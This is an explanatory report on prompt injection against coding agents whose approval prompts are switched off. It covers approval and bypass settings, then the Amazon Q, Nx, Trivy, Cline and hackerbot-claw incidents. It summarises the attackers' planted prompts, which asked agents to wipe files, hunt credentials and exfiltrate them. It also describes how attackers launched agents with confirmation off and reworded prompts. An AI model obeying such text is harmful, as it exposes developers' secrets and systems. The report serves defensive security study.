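# Prompt injection incidents in coding agents that run without asking for approval

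## How coding agents ask for approval and how approval is switched off

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services for a programming task. Well-known examples are Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Earlier assistants completed a line of code or answered questions in a chat window. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates the first assistants that act on their own to 2024.

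Coding agents can do things that are hard to undo, so most can wait for a person to approve or refuse each action, which is called per-command confirmation. Most can also run with auto-approval, which is any setting that lets actions go ahead without a person confirming each one. The choice matters much more when an attacker can write text that the agent will read. Prompt injection is text planted in a bug report, file, web page or other material that the agent reads and treats as instructions.

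### What happens in one task

The agent starts by reading the user's request and any files, bug reports or web pages that seem relevant to it. The model then produces a tool call, a request for one action, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a service. Agents reach many of these services, such as GitHub, through an MCP server, a program that follows a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The program around the model checks each call against the user's settings and then runs it, refuses it or asks the user to approve it. That program adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the cycle repeats.

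A call that passes the check normally runs with the developer's privileges, so it can use the developer's files, saved logins and network. The main exception is a call that runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

Planted text can change what the model attempts. It cannot directly change the check, because, as Anthropic points out for Claude Code, the program enforces the permission rules and the model does not. (An agent that can edit the file holding those rules is another matter.)

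### Why a model follows text it should only read

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant only for data. Programmers can eliminate SQL injection by sending the query and its data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request and a stranger's bug report as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them.

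Developers can mark some passages as data, or train the model to give the user's words priority. David C expects such measures to make prompt injection harder but doubts that any will stop it altogether. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges manages to use for their own ends. On this view, an injection could at worst do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so the sensible response is to restrict those tools.

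At the lowest level of Maloyan and Namiot's threat model, the attacker needs only to post an issue (a bug report or request on a code-hosting site), a comment or a web page, and has no access to anything private.

### An invented example

Suppose a stranger files an issue on the public code page of a recipe website. He correctly reports that the site prints tablespoons where it should print teaspoons, but his last paragraph adds that any AI assistant working on the issue should also post a comment recommending a certain brand of tea. The site's maintainer, who has no interest in advertising tea, tells her agent to fix the issue.

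When the agent reads the issue, the planted text enters its context. If an approval prompt appears at this step, it shows that the agent wants to open the issue, which is what she asked for. The agent then corrects the conversion table and runs the tests. She may have to approve either step, and she would. Next, the agent proposes a call to post a comment. With per-command confirmation on, the prompt shows a comment about tea, and she refuses it, so nothing is posted even though the injection worked on the model. With confirmation off, the comment appears under her name because the agent used her login.

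An approval prompt can therefore stop an unwanted step only after the model has decided to take it and before it takes effect, and only if the agent asks for approval for that kind of step. If the stranger had asked for a line about tea in the project's own README file, many agents would have written it without asking the user. She might have noticed the line later when she looked over the changes.

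### Actions that often never prompt

Read-only actions are the largest group that agents run without asking for approval. Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands (such as listing a folder, printing a file or searching text) that run without a prompt in every mode, with some exceptions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the same default for common read-only commands run by agents in the editor Visual Studio Code. According to *Run Modes*, Cursor's agent can even read files outside the project without approval, unless the user changes a setting. Cursor did not add that setting until 1 October 2026.

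An agent can pick up planted text whenever it reads a file or web page, and an agent already following planted text can find data worth stealing the same way. Vendors generally don't require approval for reading, understandably, because it looks harmless. Microsoft has one of the few checks on incoming text. In an older type of session that it is retiring, the user approves contact with a web address and then separately approves adding the fetched content to the conversation.

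Claude Code has a mode that accepts all edits inside the project, along with commands that move or delete files in the project folder. Such edits also skip review in its classifier mode, described below. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a developer can inspect them later through version control, which records every change to the code. Anthropic makes exceptions for paths that hold configuration. A command added to a terminal's start-up file, for instance, runs the next time somebody opens a terminal.

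Of the four agents, Codex has the most freedom to act without asking, within set limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard preset in which the agent reads, edits and runs commands in the project folder without asking. A sandbox stops those commands from using the network or writing outside the folder, and the agent must ask before doing either.

### Switching confirmation off, from narrow to broad

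Users often turn on auto-approval from the approval prompt itself. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, it shows the command and lets the user approve it once, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, or reject it. Some prompts also offer to let a classifier make later approval decisions.

The narrowest way to switch off approval is to choose "Don't ask again" for a particular request. Claude Code saves that answer in the project's settings and applies it to every later session in the project. "Always Allow" in Visual Studio Code also persists after a restart and covers the command, site or path shown, but Microsoft also lets a user tick one box to trust every tool from an MCP server.

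Such a saved answer is an allow rule, a setting that lets the agent use one tool or run one kind of command without asking. Developers can also write these rules themselves, using wildcards. In Claude Code, a rule that covers one subcommand of git, the usual version-control program, allows roughly what it appears to, but a rule that covers all of git also allows an option that makes git start any program the caller names. Microsoft calls its own command matching "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because a disguised command can get past it. Even when matching works perfectly, it checks only the form of a command. If the recipe site's maintainer had allowed comment-posting last month for good reasons, the rule would also allow the tea comment.

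An approval classifier is broader. It uses a second model to decide, in place of the user, whether a call may run, typically by comparing the action with what the user asked for. It would have a fair chance of stopping the tea comment, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Cursor all warn that their classifiers can be wrong. If the classifier blocks a call, Visual Studio Code passes it to the user, whereas Claude Code first tells the agent to find another way and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

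Classifiers have quickly gone from an option to the norm. When Anthropic announced auto mode as a research preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode. Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users on 22 May 2026 and made its classifier the recommended default a week later, though an empty list of allowed actions still gives the old behaviour. A developer who has never changed a setting may therefore be running an agent without per-command confirmation, so it is harder than it was in 2025 to say who switched approval off.

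Bypass mode removes all or nearly all confirmation prompts for a session. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) notes that it is popularly called "yolo mode" and announces a setting that lets companies forbid it. Anthropic tells users that bypass mode in Claude Code "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and recommends using it only on isolated machines. Even in this mode, Claude Code still enforces rules that forbid an action, and a command to delete the user's home directory normally triggers a prompt or a refusal.

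In unattended runs, nobody is there to approve a call, whatever the settings. Many of these are repository automation, meaning jobs that a server starts when something happens in a code repository, such as someone opening an issue. The designer has to decide in advance what happens to a call that would normally need approval, and the result can be very strict or very loose. Claude Code's non-interactive runs now refuse such a call unless a rule or another configured check approves it. Cursor's cloud agents run on a machine of their own and never ask for approval.

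Switching off approval and switching off the sandbox are separate decisions, which the word "yolo" tends to blur. The vendors' documents describe these combinations:

| Program | Where an ordinary session starts | Broadest setting | Sandbox under that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Classifier reviews most risky actions | Bypass mode | Optional; by default a command can retry outside it |
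| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Manual approval | Allow all | Still limits terminal commands if the user has turned it on |
| Cursor | Classifier, plus a sandbox for many commands | Run Everything | None |
| Codex | Free inside the sandboxed project, prompts beyond it | Full bypass | None |

Codex can also run without asking for approval while keeping its sandbox. No one then approves an injected agent's actions, but the sandbox still blocks network access unless the developer has allowed it.

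### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named the combination that makes theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Suppose the stranger at the recipe site wants the maintainer's unpublished recipes instead of a plug for tea. His issue supplies the untrusted content, and the agent can open her private files and post a public comment. The theft fails, at least by that route, if any one of the three is missing, for example if the agent reads only her own files and never sees his request, or if it cannot post the recipes anywhere.

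Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* observes that a single tool, GitHub's own MCP server, let an agent read strangers' issues, read private repositories and submit changes for others to see. Each of these is an ordinary part of programming work. Approval prompts handle this combination poorly because they show one call at a time, while the danger comes from the sequence. The read probably never triggered a prompt, so preventing a leak depends on the maintainer looking closely at what the outgoing comment contains.

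David C repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, an agent that had read the stranger's issue could no longer open her private recipes. Product defaults mostly restrict the agent's ability to send data out instead. OpenAI turns off network access for the commands Codex runs. Cursor's sandbox blocks it except for a list of addresses that programmers commonly need, including github.com. Anyone with an account can publish there, so data could still leave that way.

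The combination explains data theft but few other attacks. To delete files or add a back door to a program, an attacker needs planted text and an agent with the right tools, but no way to send stolen data out.

### How to read a reported case

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it oversteps in trying to help, it misjudges the consequences, planted text redirects it, or the model pursues a goal of its own. Only the third is prompt injection. An incident in which an agent wipes a database while trying to help may show the value of a confirmation prompt, but it isn't evidence about attackers.

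The first thing to establish about an injection incident is whether confirmation was off and, if so, who switched it off. It may have been the developer, the vendor through a default, or whoever configured a server job. An attacker can also do it, by starting an agent in bypass mode or inducing it to loosen its own settings. Vendors have blocked some of these methods. For example, Claude Code ignores a request for bypass mode in a project's own settings files, so downloading a hostile project does not turn bypass mode on.

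Reports of prompt injection also differ in whether anything happened to real users. In an attack, someone hostile targets people who have not agreed to take part, though the malicious text can reach many machines and do nothing on most of them. A demonstration is a researcher's proof, usually on their own accounts and data, that an attack can work. An advisory is a public notice, from a vendor or a researcher, that particular versions of a product have a flaw. It often carries a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and it may appear without anyone ever having used the flaw. Maloyan and Namiot report more than 30 CVEs in major coding assistants, but that figure does not measure how many users were attacked.

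Controlled tests produce two other kinds of number. The attack success rate is the share of injection attempts after which the agent carries out the attacker's action. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or model, blocks. When every call is approved automatically, the attack success rate measures how often the model follows the injected instructions. The number of attacks a human reviewer would have stopped also depends on the catch rate and on whether the harmful calls would have triggered an approval prompt.

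## Real attacks that started agents with approval already off: Amazon Q, Nx and Trivy

In three attacks between July 2025 and February 2026, the attacker switched confirmation off. Each attacker slipped code into software that developers routinely install. The code tried to start a coding agent on the developer's machine in bypass mode, with a prompt already supplied. These were supply-chain attacks, meaning that the malicious code reached victims through a supplier they trusted.

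### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as an extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS develops the extension publicly on GitHub, where anyone can submit a pull request (a proposed change for the owners to review). According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the attacker claimed to have submitted a pull request on 13 July and then received administrator credentials "on a silver platter".

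AWS (2025) describes how the attack worked in a bulletin about CodeBuild, its service for building and testing software. A build runs the code in the pull request, so a stranger's code could run on the build machine and read the project's GitHub token from memory. A token works like a password for a program, and this one gave write access to the repository. The attacker used it to commit code directly, without having to get the change past a reviewer. AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which was released on 17 July.

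In the prompt, the attacker told the agent to return the computer to a near-factory state by deleting the user's files, and then to delete the user's cloud resources. The targets included storage buckets, virtual servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The code was meant to pass this prompt to Q's command-line program with an option that trusts every tool, so Q would not have asked for approval before deleting anything.

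AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) concludes that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, also reports a mistake in the command that was supposed to start Q. AWSInsider attributes the failure to the prompt's formatting, but the fault was in the code that launches the agent. No model received the prompt, so the case is no evidence about whether Q would have obeyed it.

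The news site 404 Media broke the story on the morning of 23 July. AWS published its bulletin that evening, with the repaired version 1.85.0 already out, so 1.84.0 was the current release for about six days at most. (AWSInsider dates the bulletin to 19 July, but AWS's own page gives 23 July.)

The Stack quotes a critic who argued that AWS could not confidently say nothing had happened on customers' machines. That objection would be fair against most such assurances, but it is weaker here because a launch command with a mistake in it fails the same way everywhere, and AWS could establish that by reading the code. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity asked, among other things, what else the stolen token could reach and how long AWS's repositories had been exposed. Those questions are harder to answer from the code alone.

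The attacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose AWS's "security theater" and had made the wiper defective on purpose, to see whether the company would own up. In *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, 404 Media also judged the risk of wiped computers to be low. Nobody can confirm the motive from the code, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as a careless one. Wiz observed that the attacker tried to keep the code from running in test environments, but this doesn't settle the question, since someone planting a warning would also need to get it past testing.

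AWS's first notice described an attempt at a "potentially unapproved code modification". The 25 July version states that the malicious code shipped with the extension. The reporter Kevin McLaughlin wrote that if owning up was the test, AWS failed it.

Reports of the attack often cite nearly a million users. SC Media's figure is 964,000 installs since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's marketplace. That total includes people who installed the extension long before July and may have stopped using it, and it does not measure how many machines received version 1.84.0. According to AWS's finding, there were no victims, regardless of how many machines received that version.

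### Nx, August 2025

In an attack on Nx a month later, the malicious code worked. Nx is a free tool for building and testing large software projects, installed about 6 million times a week through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's post-mortem (Strumpflohner, 2025), explains that attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's server jobs to steal its npm publishing token. On 26 August, the attackers used the token to upload tampered versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours.

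An npm package can carry a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. In this case the script ran on macOS and Linux and collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords for other services. It also looked for three coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line program and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with confirmation off and prompted it to search the disk and list the locations of interesting files. The script uploaded what it collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where the attacker or anyone else could download it.

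Those repositories stayed public for around eight hours before GitHub disabled the first batch, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025). Wiz found that the malware often arrived through Nx's editor extension, so some victims may not have knowingly installed anything that day.

The agent only produced a list of file names, and ordinary code carried out the theft. In two of the three versions of the prompt, the attacker told the agent not to open the files, or to open them only as far as needed to confirm that they were text.

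Because the stolen data sat in public, outsiders could measure how well the agents had done. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans GitHub for leaked credentials, both went through the repositories:

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks examined | Over 1,000 | 1,079 repositories with at least one secret |
| Machines with a coding agent | About 50% | 33% |
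| Agent searches that produced something | Files leaked from 225 users | List written on 95 of 366 targeted systems |
| Secrets leaked by all methods | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |

Neither company explains the gap between 50% and 33%. GitGuardian published its agent figures on 28 August, two days after the attack, and Wiz published later, so the samples probably differ somewhat.

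Wiz puts the overall success rate at under a quarter of cases but does not say whether a "case" means any victim or only a victim with an agent. The first reading fits its other numbers better, since 225 users out of a little over 1,000 is just under a quarter. On that reading, the attack obtained files through the agent on roughly two in five of the machines that had one. GitGuardian's rate for machines with an agent is lower, at 26%.

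Many of the successes also gave the attacker nothing useful, because the agent searched only the folder that Nx was in and the upload contained just 14 or 15 harmless Nx files. In the roughly 20,000 files that leaked through the agents' lists, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no theft of cryptocurrency, although the attacker's first prompt targeted wallets.

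The agents contributed under 5% of the 2,000-odd secrets in the whole leak, and the rest came from the plain script. The agents' contribution was equal to less than 10% of the 1,100 or so secrets that GitGuardian found still valid.

The worst consequences also came from the plain script. Wiz counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets appeared in public. Each lost at least a GitHub token, because the malware needed one to create the repository. GitHub was slow to cancel these tokens, and almost 90% still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after it took the repositories down.

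That day the attackers began using the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 further secrets in them. The attackers could have done all of this even if none of the victims had installed a coding agent.

### Why most of the agents' searches failed

By Wiz's count, Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Few other figures show how models respond to a real attacker on developers' machines.

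The attacker changed the prompt's wording during the attack. The earliest version asked for files that looked like wallets and keys. A later one claimed that the agent was carrying out an authorised penetration test, meaning a break-in that the owner has commissioned to find weaknesses. That claim seems to have backfired, because Wiz traced some refusals to that phrase. The attacker then made a plain request for configuration files, without claiming authorisation. The refusal rate of a quarter is therefore an average over better and worse wordings, and an attacker with more than a few hours to experiment might have lowered it.

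Many runs failed for other reasons. Some victims had run out of credit with the AI company, and others had broken logins or faulty MCP settings. On some machines, the attacker could not turn off approval because Claude Code needed the user to approve bypass mode first. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because the program keeps the agent inside the project folder by default. Refusals stopped about the same share of Claude runs, but the attacker could not get around the folder limit by rephrasing the request.

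In GitGuardian's count, the agent never wrote the list on 271 of 366 targeted systems, or 74%. GitGuardian says that many agents refused, some of them stating that the task looked like credential harvesting, but it doesn't say how many. Wiz's catalogue of broken logins and misdirected searches suggests that refusals account for only part of the 271.

GitGuardian calls the refusals "an unintentional but valuable security control". They kept some extra files private, but the script took the tokens without the agent's help, so a refusal didn't prevent the main theft. The rates are also for models from August 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse with the same prompts.

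### Trivy, February 2026

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, during an automated campaign against repository workflows, an attacker stole credentials from the project. The attacker used them to publish two tampered versions of Trivy's Visual Studio Code extension on OpenVSX, an extension registry separate from Microsoft's marketplace.

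Version 1.8.12 appeared on 27 February and 1.8.13 on 28 February, and both were gone by the end of the 28th, according to HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy with Malicious AI Prompts* (2026). Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, puts the exposure at about 34 hours. Sources disagree about when the attack started. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, places the whole takeover within 45 minutes on the morning of 28 February. However, a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's audit logs, reproduced by Robert, shows the stolen token already in use around midday on the 27th. The logs are the better evidence and match the upload dates.

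The Trivy attacker left far more to the agent than the Nx attacker had, since the agent itself had to find the secrets and send them out. Whenever a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Kiro), each in its most permissive mode. They ran in the background with no visible output, and the extension otherwise worked as usual.

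For 1.8.12, the attacker wrote a prompt of about 2,000 words that gave the agent the role of a forensic investigator. The prompt instructed the agent to collect credentials and other sensitive data and report them through every channel it could find, including email and workplace chat. According to Cohen, the prompt described this as a legal duty and refusal as obstruction.

The security company Socket, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), pointed out that the data would scatter and the attacker had no reliable way to collect it. The shorter prompt in 1.8.13 told the agent to write a report and put it in a new repository in the victim's GitHub account. Socket noted that even these instructions were vague enough that an agent might make the repository private, which would keep the attacker from seeing it.

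According to The Hacker News, the attack could do harm only if the developer had one of the two versions from OpenVSX and at least one of the five agents, the agent's program accepted the permissive options, and the agent could reach sensitive data. For 1.8.13, the developer also had to be logged in to GitHub's command-line program. The model then had to carry out the request, which was far from certain in the Nx attack.

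No victims have been confirmed. Cohen and Robert both report that no public repository with the name in the attacker's prompt had turned up. Cohen infers that either nobody installed 1.8.13 in time or the data left by the other channels named in the earlier prompt. The agents may also have refused, failed to start, or created private repositories. The 1.8.12 prompt gave agents no reason to create that repository, so its absence is not evidence about that version. Robert found no published figure for how many people installed either version. Unlike with Amazon Q, where there is a technical reason to believe that nobody was harmed, the only evidence here is a lack of reports.

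NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows the severity score GitHub assigned, 10.0 out of 10. The score measures how bad the consequences could be, not how many people suffered them. The entry names only version 1.8.12, while OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), a record in a database of malicious packages, lists both versions.

As with Nx, the confirmed damage came from the stolen credentials. The attacker deleted years of Trivy releases, which broke other projects' automated security checks. According to Aqua Security (2026), the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attacker returned on 19 March to tamper with the version labels of Trivy's GitHub tools.

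Models can still refuse requests when approval is off, and in the Nx attack they often did. Cohen therefore goes further than the evidence in claiming that agents in permissive modes execute requests without judging whether they have real authority behind them. Cohen also reports that Claude Code, in the same campaign, twice refused instructions planted in a repository it was reviewing.

### What the attackers gained by using an agent

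In all three attacks, the malicious code was already set to run on the developer's machine before any agent was involved. Both that code and the agent would run with the developer's privileges. The developer's approval habits barely mattered, because the attacker's code set the agent's launch options. A developer who had carefully approved every command could still have had an agent running in bypass mode in the background.

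These attacks are an unusual form of prompt injection because the attacker's text arrived as the user's own request. Marking outside text as data or giving the user's words priority would not help, since the text appeared to come from the user. The model could only judge the request by its content, as the models that refused appear to have done.

Wiz argues that the attackers would have done better without an agent. They could have written and tested the search code in advance, and it would have behaved the same way on every machine. An agent also sends the attacker's prompt to an AI company, which may keep a record of it and can block the attacker. The figures from Nx support Wiz's view fairly strongly, since the plain script took most of the secrets and the agents frequently returned a list of Nx's own files.

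The best argument on the other side is that these attacks may be harder to detect. Many security tools look for patterns typical of malicious code, and a request in plain English may contain none of them. The agent may also choose different commands each time. A lab that runs suspicious software to see what it does would see very little unless the test machine had a working coding agent. Some security tools may also trust a program that the developer uses every day. Wiz acknowledges these advantages, but its author suspects that the attackers used AI mostly for the novelty.

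Cohen adds, correctly, that in the Trivy attack the data would have left through GitHub, in traffic that looks normal for a developer. But the Nx script also uploaded the data it stole to victims' GitHub accounts, and it didn't need an agent to do that.

In principle, an agent could also read through an untidy disk and judge which files matter, while a script has to rely on names and patterns. The Trivy attacker seems to have been counting on this. But the only available results come from Nx, where the agents were told not to read the files properly, so those results show little about how well an agent would do if an attacker let it read them.

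Malware can also use a model without an agent on the victim's machine. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025, sends a request to a hosted model and runs the commands it returns. The attacker doesn't have to rely on which programs the victim has installed, but the model's provider can still block the requests.

### Similar attacks since

Other malware from 2026 interferes with coding agents in different ways. SC Media (2026) reports that Socket's researchers found SANDWORM_MODE, a worm (a program that spreads itself), on npm in February. The worm can use a language model on the victim's machine to rewrite its own code, presumably to make it harder to recognise. This feature was switched off in the samples the researchers examined, and they thought the worm was still in testing.

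OX Security describes an npm worm, quite possibly the same one, that waits 48 hours after infecting a machine and then tries to add malicious MCP servers to the settings of the victim's coding agents. On 23 April, the security company Mend identified a tampered version of the command-line package for the password manager Bitwarden. The tampered package spread itself through npm and stole secrets from GitHub's automated jobs. Mend's *The Butlerian Jihad* (2026) reports that it also used a new technique for "poisoning" AI assistants.

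An attacker who plants an MCP server in an agent's settings relies on the developer to start the agent. When the developer next opens it for ordinary work, it runs with whatever approval settings the developer has chosen, so the attacker doesn't need to turn confirmation off if the developer already has.

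## Agents working unattended in code repositories: the Cline case

To start an agent on a developer's own machine, an attacker first has to get malicious software onto that machine. Starting an agent in a code repository is easier, because many projects run one whenever somebody opens an issue or a pull request. On a public project, anyone with a free GitHub account can usually do that.

Projects automate this work because there is so much of it. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from staff and outsiders, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*. An agent can sort a new issue, look for duplicates or give a proposed change a first review within minutes, at any hour.

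A workflow, which is a file in the repository, sets which events start such a job and what the job does. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs the job on a temporary server. In September 2026, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (*GitInject*, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to the version of Claude Code made for these jobs. Another 2,200 refer to the equivalent for Codex and 1,600 to the one for Gemini.

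Nobody is watching that server, so if the agent stopped to ask before each command, the job would hang until a maintainer turned up. The maintainer would then have to read the issue the agent was meant to handle. A project can instead require a maintainer to approve each run before it starts. But as Isbarov and colleagues point out, refusing a run blocks the attack and also denies that contributor the service, while approving it leaves the agent as exposed as before. The maintainer also has to decide before the agent has proposed any action, and so can only judge the text the contributor submitted.

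### From an issue to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in code editors and, as a separate program, in the terminal. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started Claude Code whenever somebody opened an issue. Adnan Khan, who found a flaw in the workflow, writes in *Clinejection* that they wanted the agent to give a first response and save them work.

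Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and the workflow pasted the issue's title into the agent's instructions. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. The job's GitHub permissions looked modest by comparison. It could read the repository and write to issues but not push code changes, and the only valuable secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's models.

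Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, using his own key. He disguised the planted text as a routine set-up step. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made.

The rest of the attack went through the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Jobs on a repository's main branch share one cache. An attacker who could run code in the issue job could replace the stored packages with tampered ones, and the job that published a test version of Cline every night would then load them. That job held the publishing tokens, which could also publish regular releases because the registries did not distinguish between Cline's nightly and regular versions.

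Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He followed up three times, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number, so he published on 9 February. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the workflows and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes of publication.

The next day an anonymous emailer told Khan they had working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token. But the exposed npm token was still active because somebody had deleted the wrong one. The npm page Cline used as a check did not list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens.

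At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's terminal program. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Users were exposed for about eight hours, although the security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release within 14 minutes.

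StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, a figure repeated in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The package normally gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so the release seems to have spread at the package's usual rate. Not every download represents an affected person, since build servers download packages too. But Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some of the installations were real.

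Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project, that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data. The advisory rates the severity as low, which seems fair for what happened, though whoever held the token could have put almost anything in the release. Cline had correctly replaced the tokens for its VS Code extension on 9 February, so it was unaffected.

### What connects the injection to the token

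Rizwan confirms that the flaw existed, that it exposed the npm token and that somebody used the token. He explains what an attacker "could" have done through the issue agent, but does not say that anyone did it or how the person who published 2.3.0 got the token.

Khan concludes that somebody tampered with the cache, because Cline's nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a cache-poisoning tool he had released. He says it is unclear how they got in, but he considers the issue agent the most obvious path. He writes that the person behind the February release was "presumably" the one who had exploited the flaw.

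Other accounts omit the qualification. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw", and Willison (2026) says much the same in a note on *Clinejection*. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses "reportedly", which is closer to the evidence, because neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies an issue that carried the planted text or a log showing that Claude obeyed it.

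The inference is still a good one. An outsider needed a way to run code in a job that shared the cache. Anyone could do that through the issue agent, and neither man names another way. The anonymous email also came a week after the failed jobs, from someone who claimed to hold working tokens. If the inference is right, a stranger's text led to the installation of software that users hadn't asked for, without a developer's computer first being infected with malware. But the only direct evidence that Claude would follow such text in Cline's workflow comes from Khan's tests on a copy.

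### Which failure did what

The injection let a stranger influence the agent, but the damage depended on which tools the agent had. An agent that could only read the repository and write to issues might have posted a misleading reply. With a shell, the agent could run a program the attacker chose. Rizwan says that giving a model a shell in a job that reads untrusted text amounts to giving one to every GitHub user.

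The cache then connected a job with few permissions to a job with important ones. Anyone checking the issue workflow would have found reasonably tight stated permissions and no publishing tokens.

Deleting the wrong token was a separate mistake. The issue agent had already been gone for eight days when version 2.3.0 came out on 17 February. If Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, that release would not have happened, even if someone had stolen the token weeks earlier. The workflow would have been gone 30 days before the first signs of tampering if Cline had acted on Khan's report when he sent it.

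Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. This made no difference on 17 February, because anyone with the token could publish to npm without going through Cline's release process. Requiring approval for each command in the issue job might have helped, but in Khan's test the agent proposed what looked like the installation of a helper tool, and a maintainer in a hurry could easily have agreed to it.

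Cline's changes address each of these failures:

| Failure | Cline's response |
|---|---|
| Agent acted on strangers' text | Removed the AI issue workflows |
| Agent had a shell | Will limit future automation to reading, without a shell |
| Jobs shared a cache | Stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials |
| Exposed token stayed active | Replaced long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a specific workflow; now tests that old ones no longer work |
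| Nobody answered the report | Is setting up a disclosure process with response deadlines |

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

A few days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows across public repositories. The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Varun Sharma (2026), in StepSecurity's article *hackerbot-claw*, dates the activity from 21 February to 2 March 2026 and lists seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog. Hamsen and colleagues found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories in GitHub's log of the account's activity between 27 February and 2 March.

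Sharma gives the number of compromised targets as four, five and six in different parts of the same article, apparently after updating it as the campaign went on. Most of these attacks did not target a model, so the total is not a count of prompt injections. They used an older weakness, in which a workflow runs code from a stranger's pull request, or pastes a file name into a command, with the project's own permissions. The attacker used this weakness to take a token from a popular list of Go software and the credential behind the Trivy extension.

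The attacker tried to steer agents in two projects. One belonged to Datadog, where Claude sorts incoming issues and assigns them to teams. On 27 February the attacker opened two issues there within 20 minutes. The attacker planted text in them instructing Claude to label every open issue, add the attacker to the file that lists who owns the code, and write a short story about hackerbot-claw. Claude identified both issues as manipulation and carried on sorting. The attacker seems to have studied the target, because the planted text referred to defensive instructions in Datadog's prompt.

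Two hours earlier, the same attacker had succeeded in another Datadog repository, through a workflow that used no agent. An ordinary script ran a command hidden in a file name, and the attacker used it to push a harmless change to a new branch. Datadog's rules kept the attacker away from the main branch, and the job held no important secrets. The script was easier to hijack than the model that morning, which matters when comparing agents with the automation they replace.

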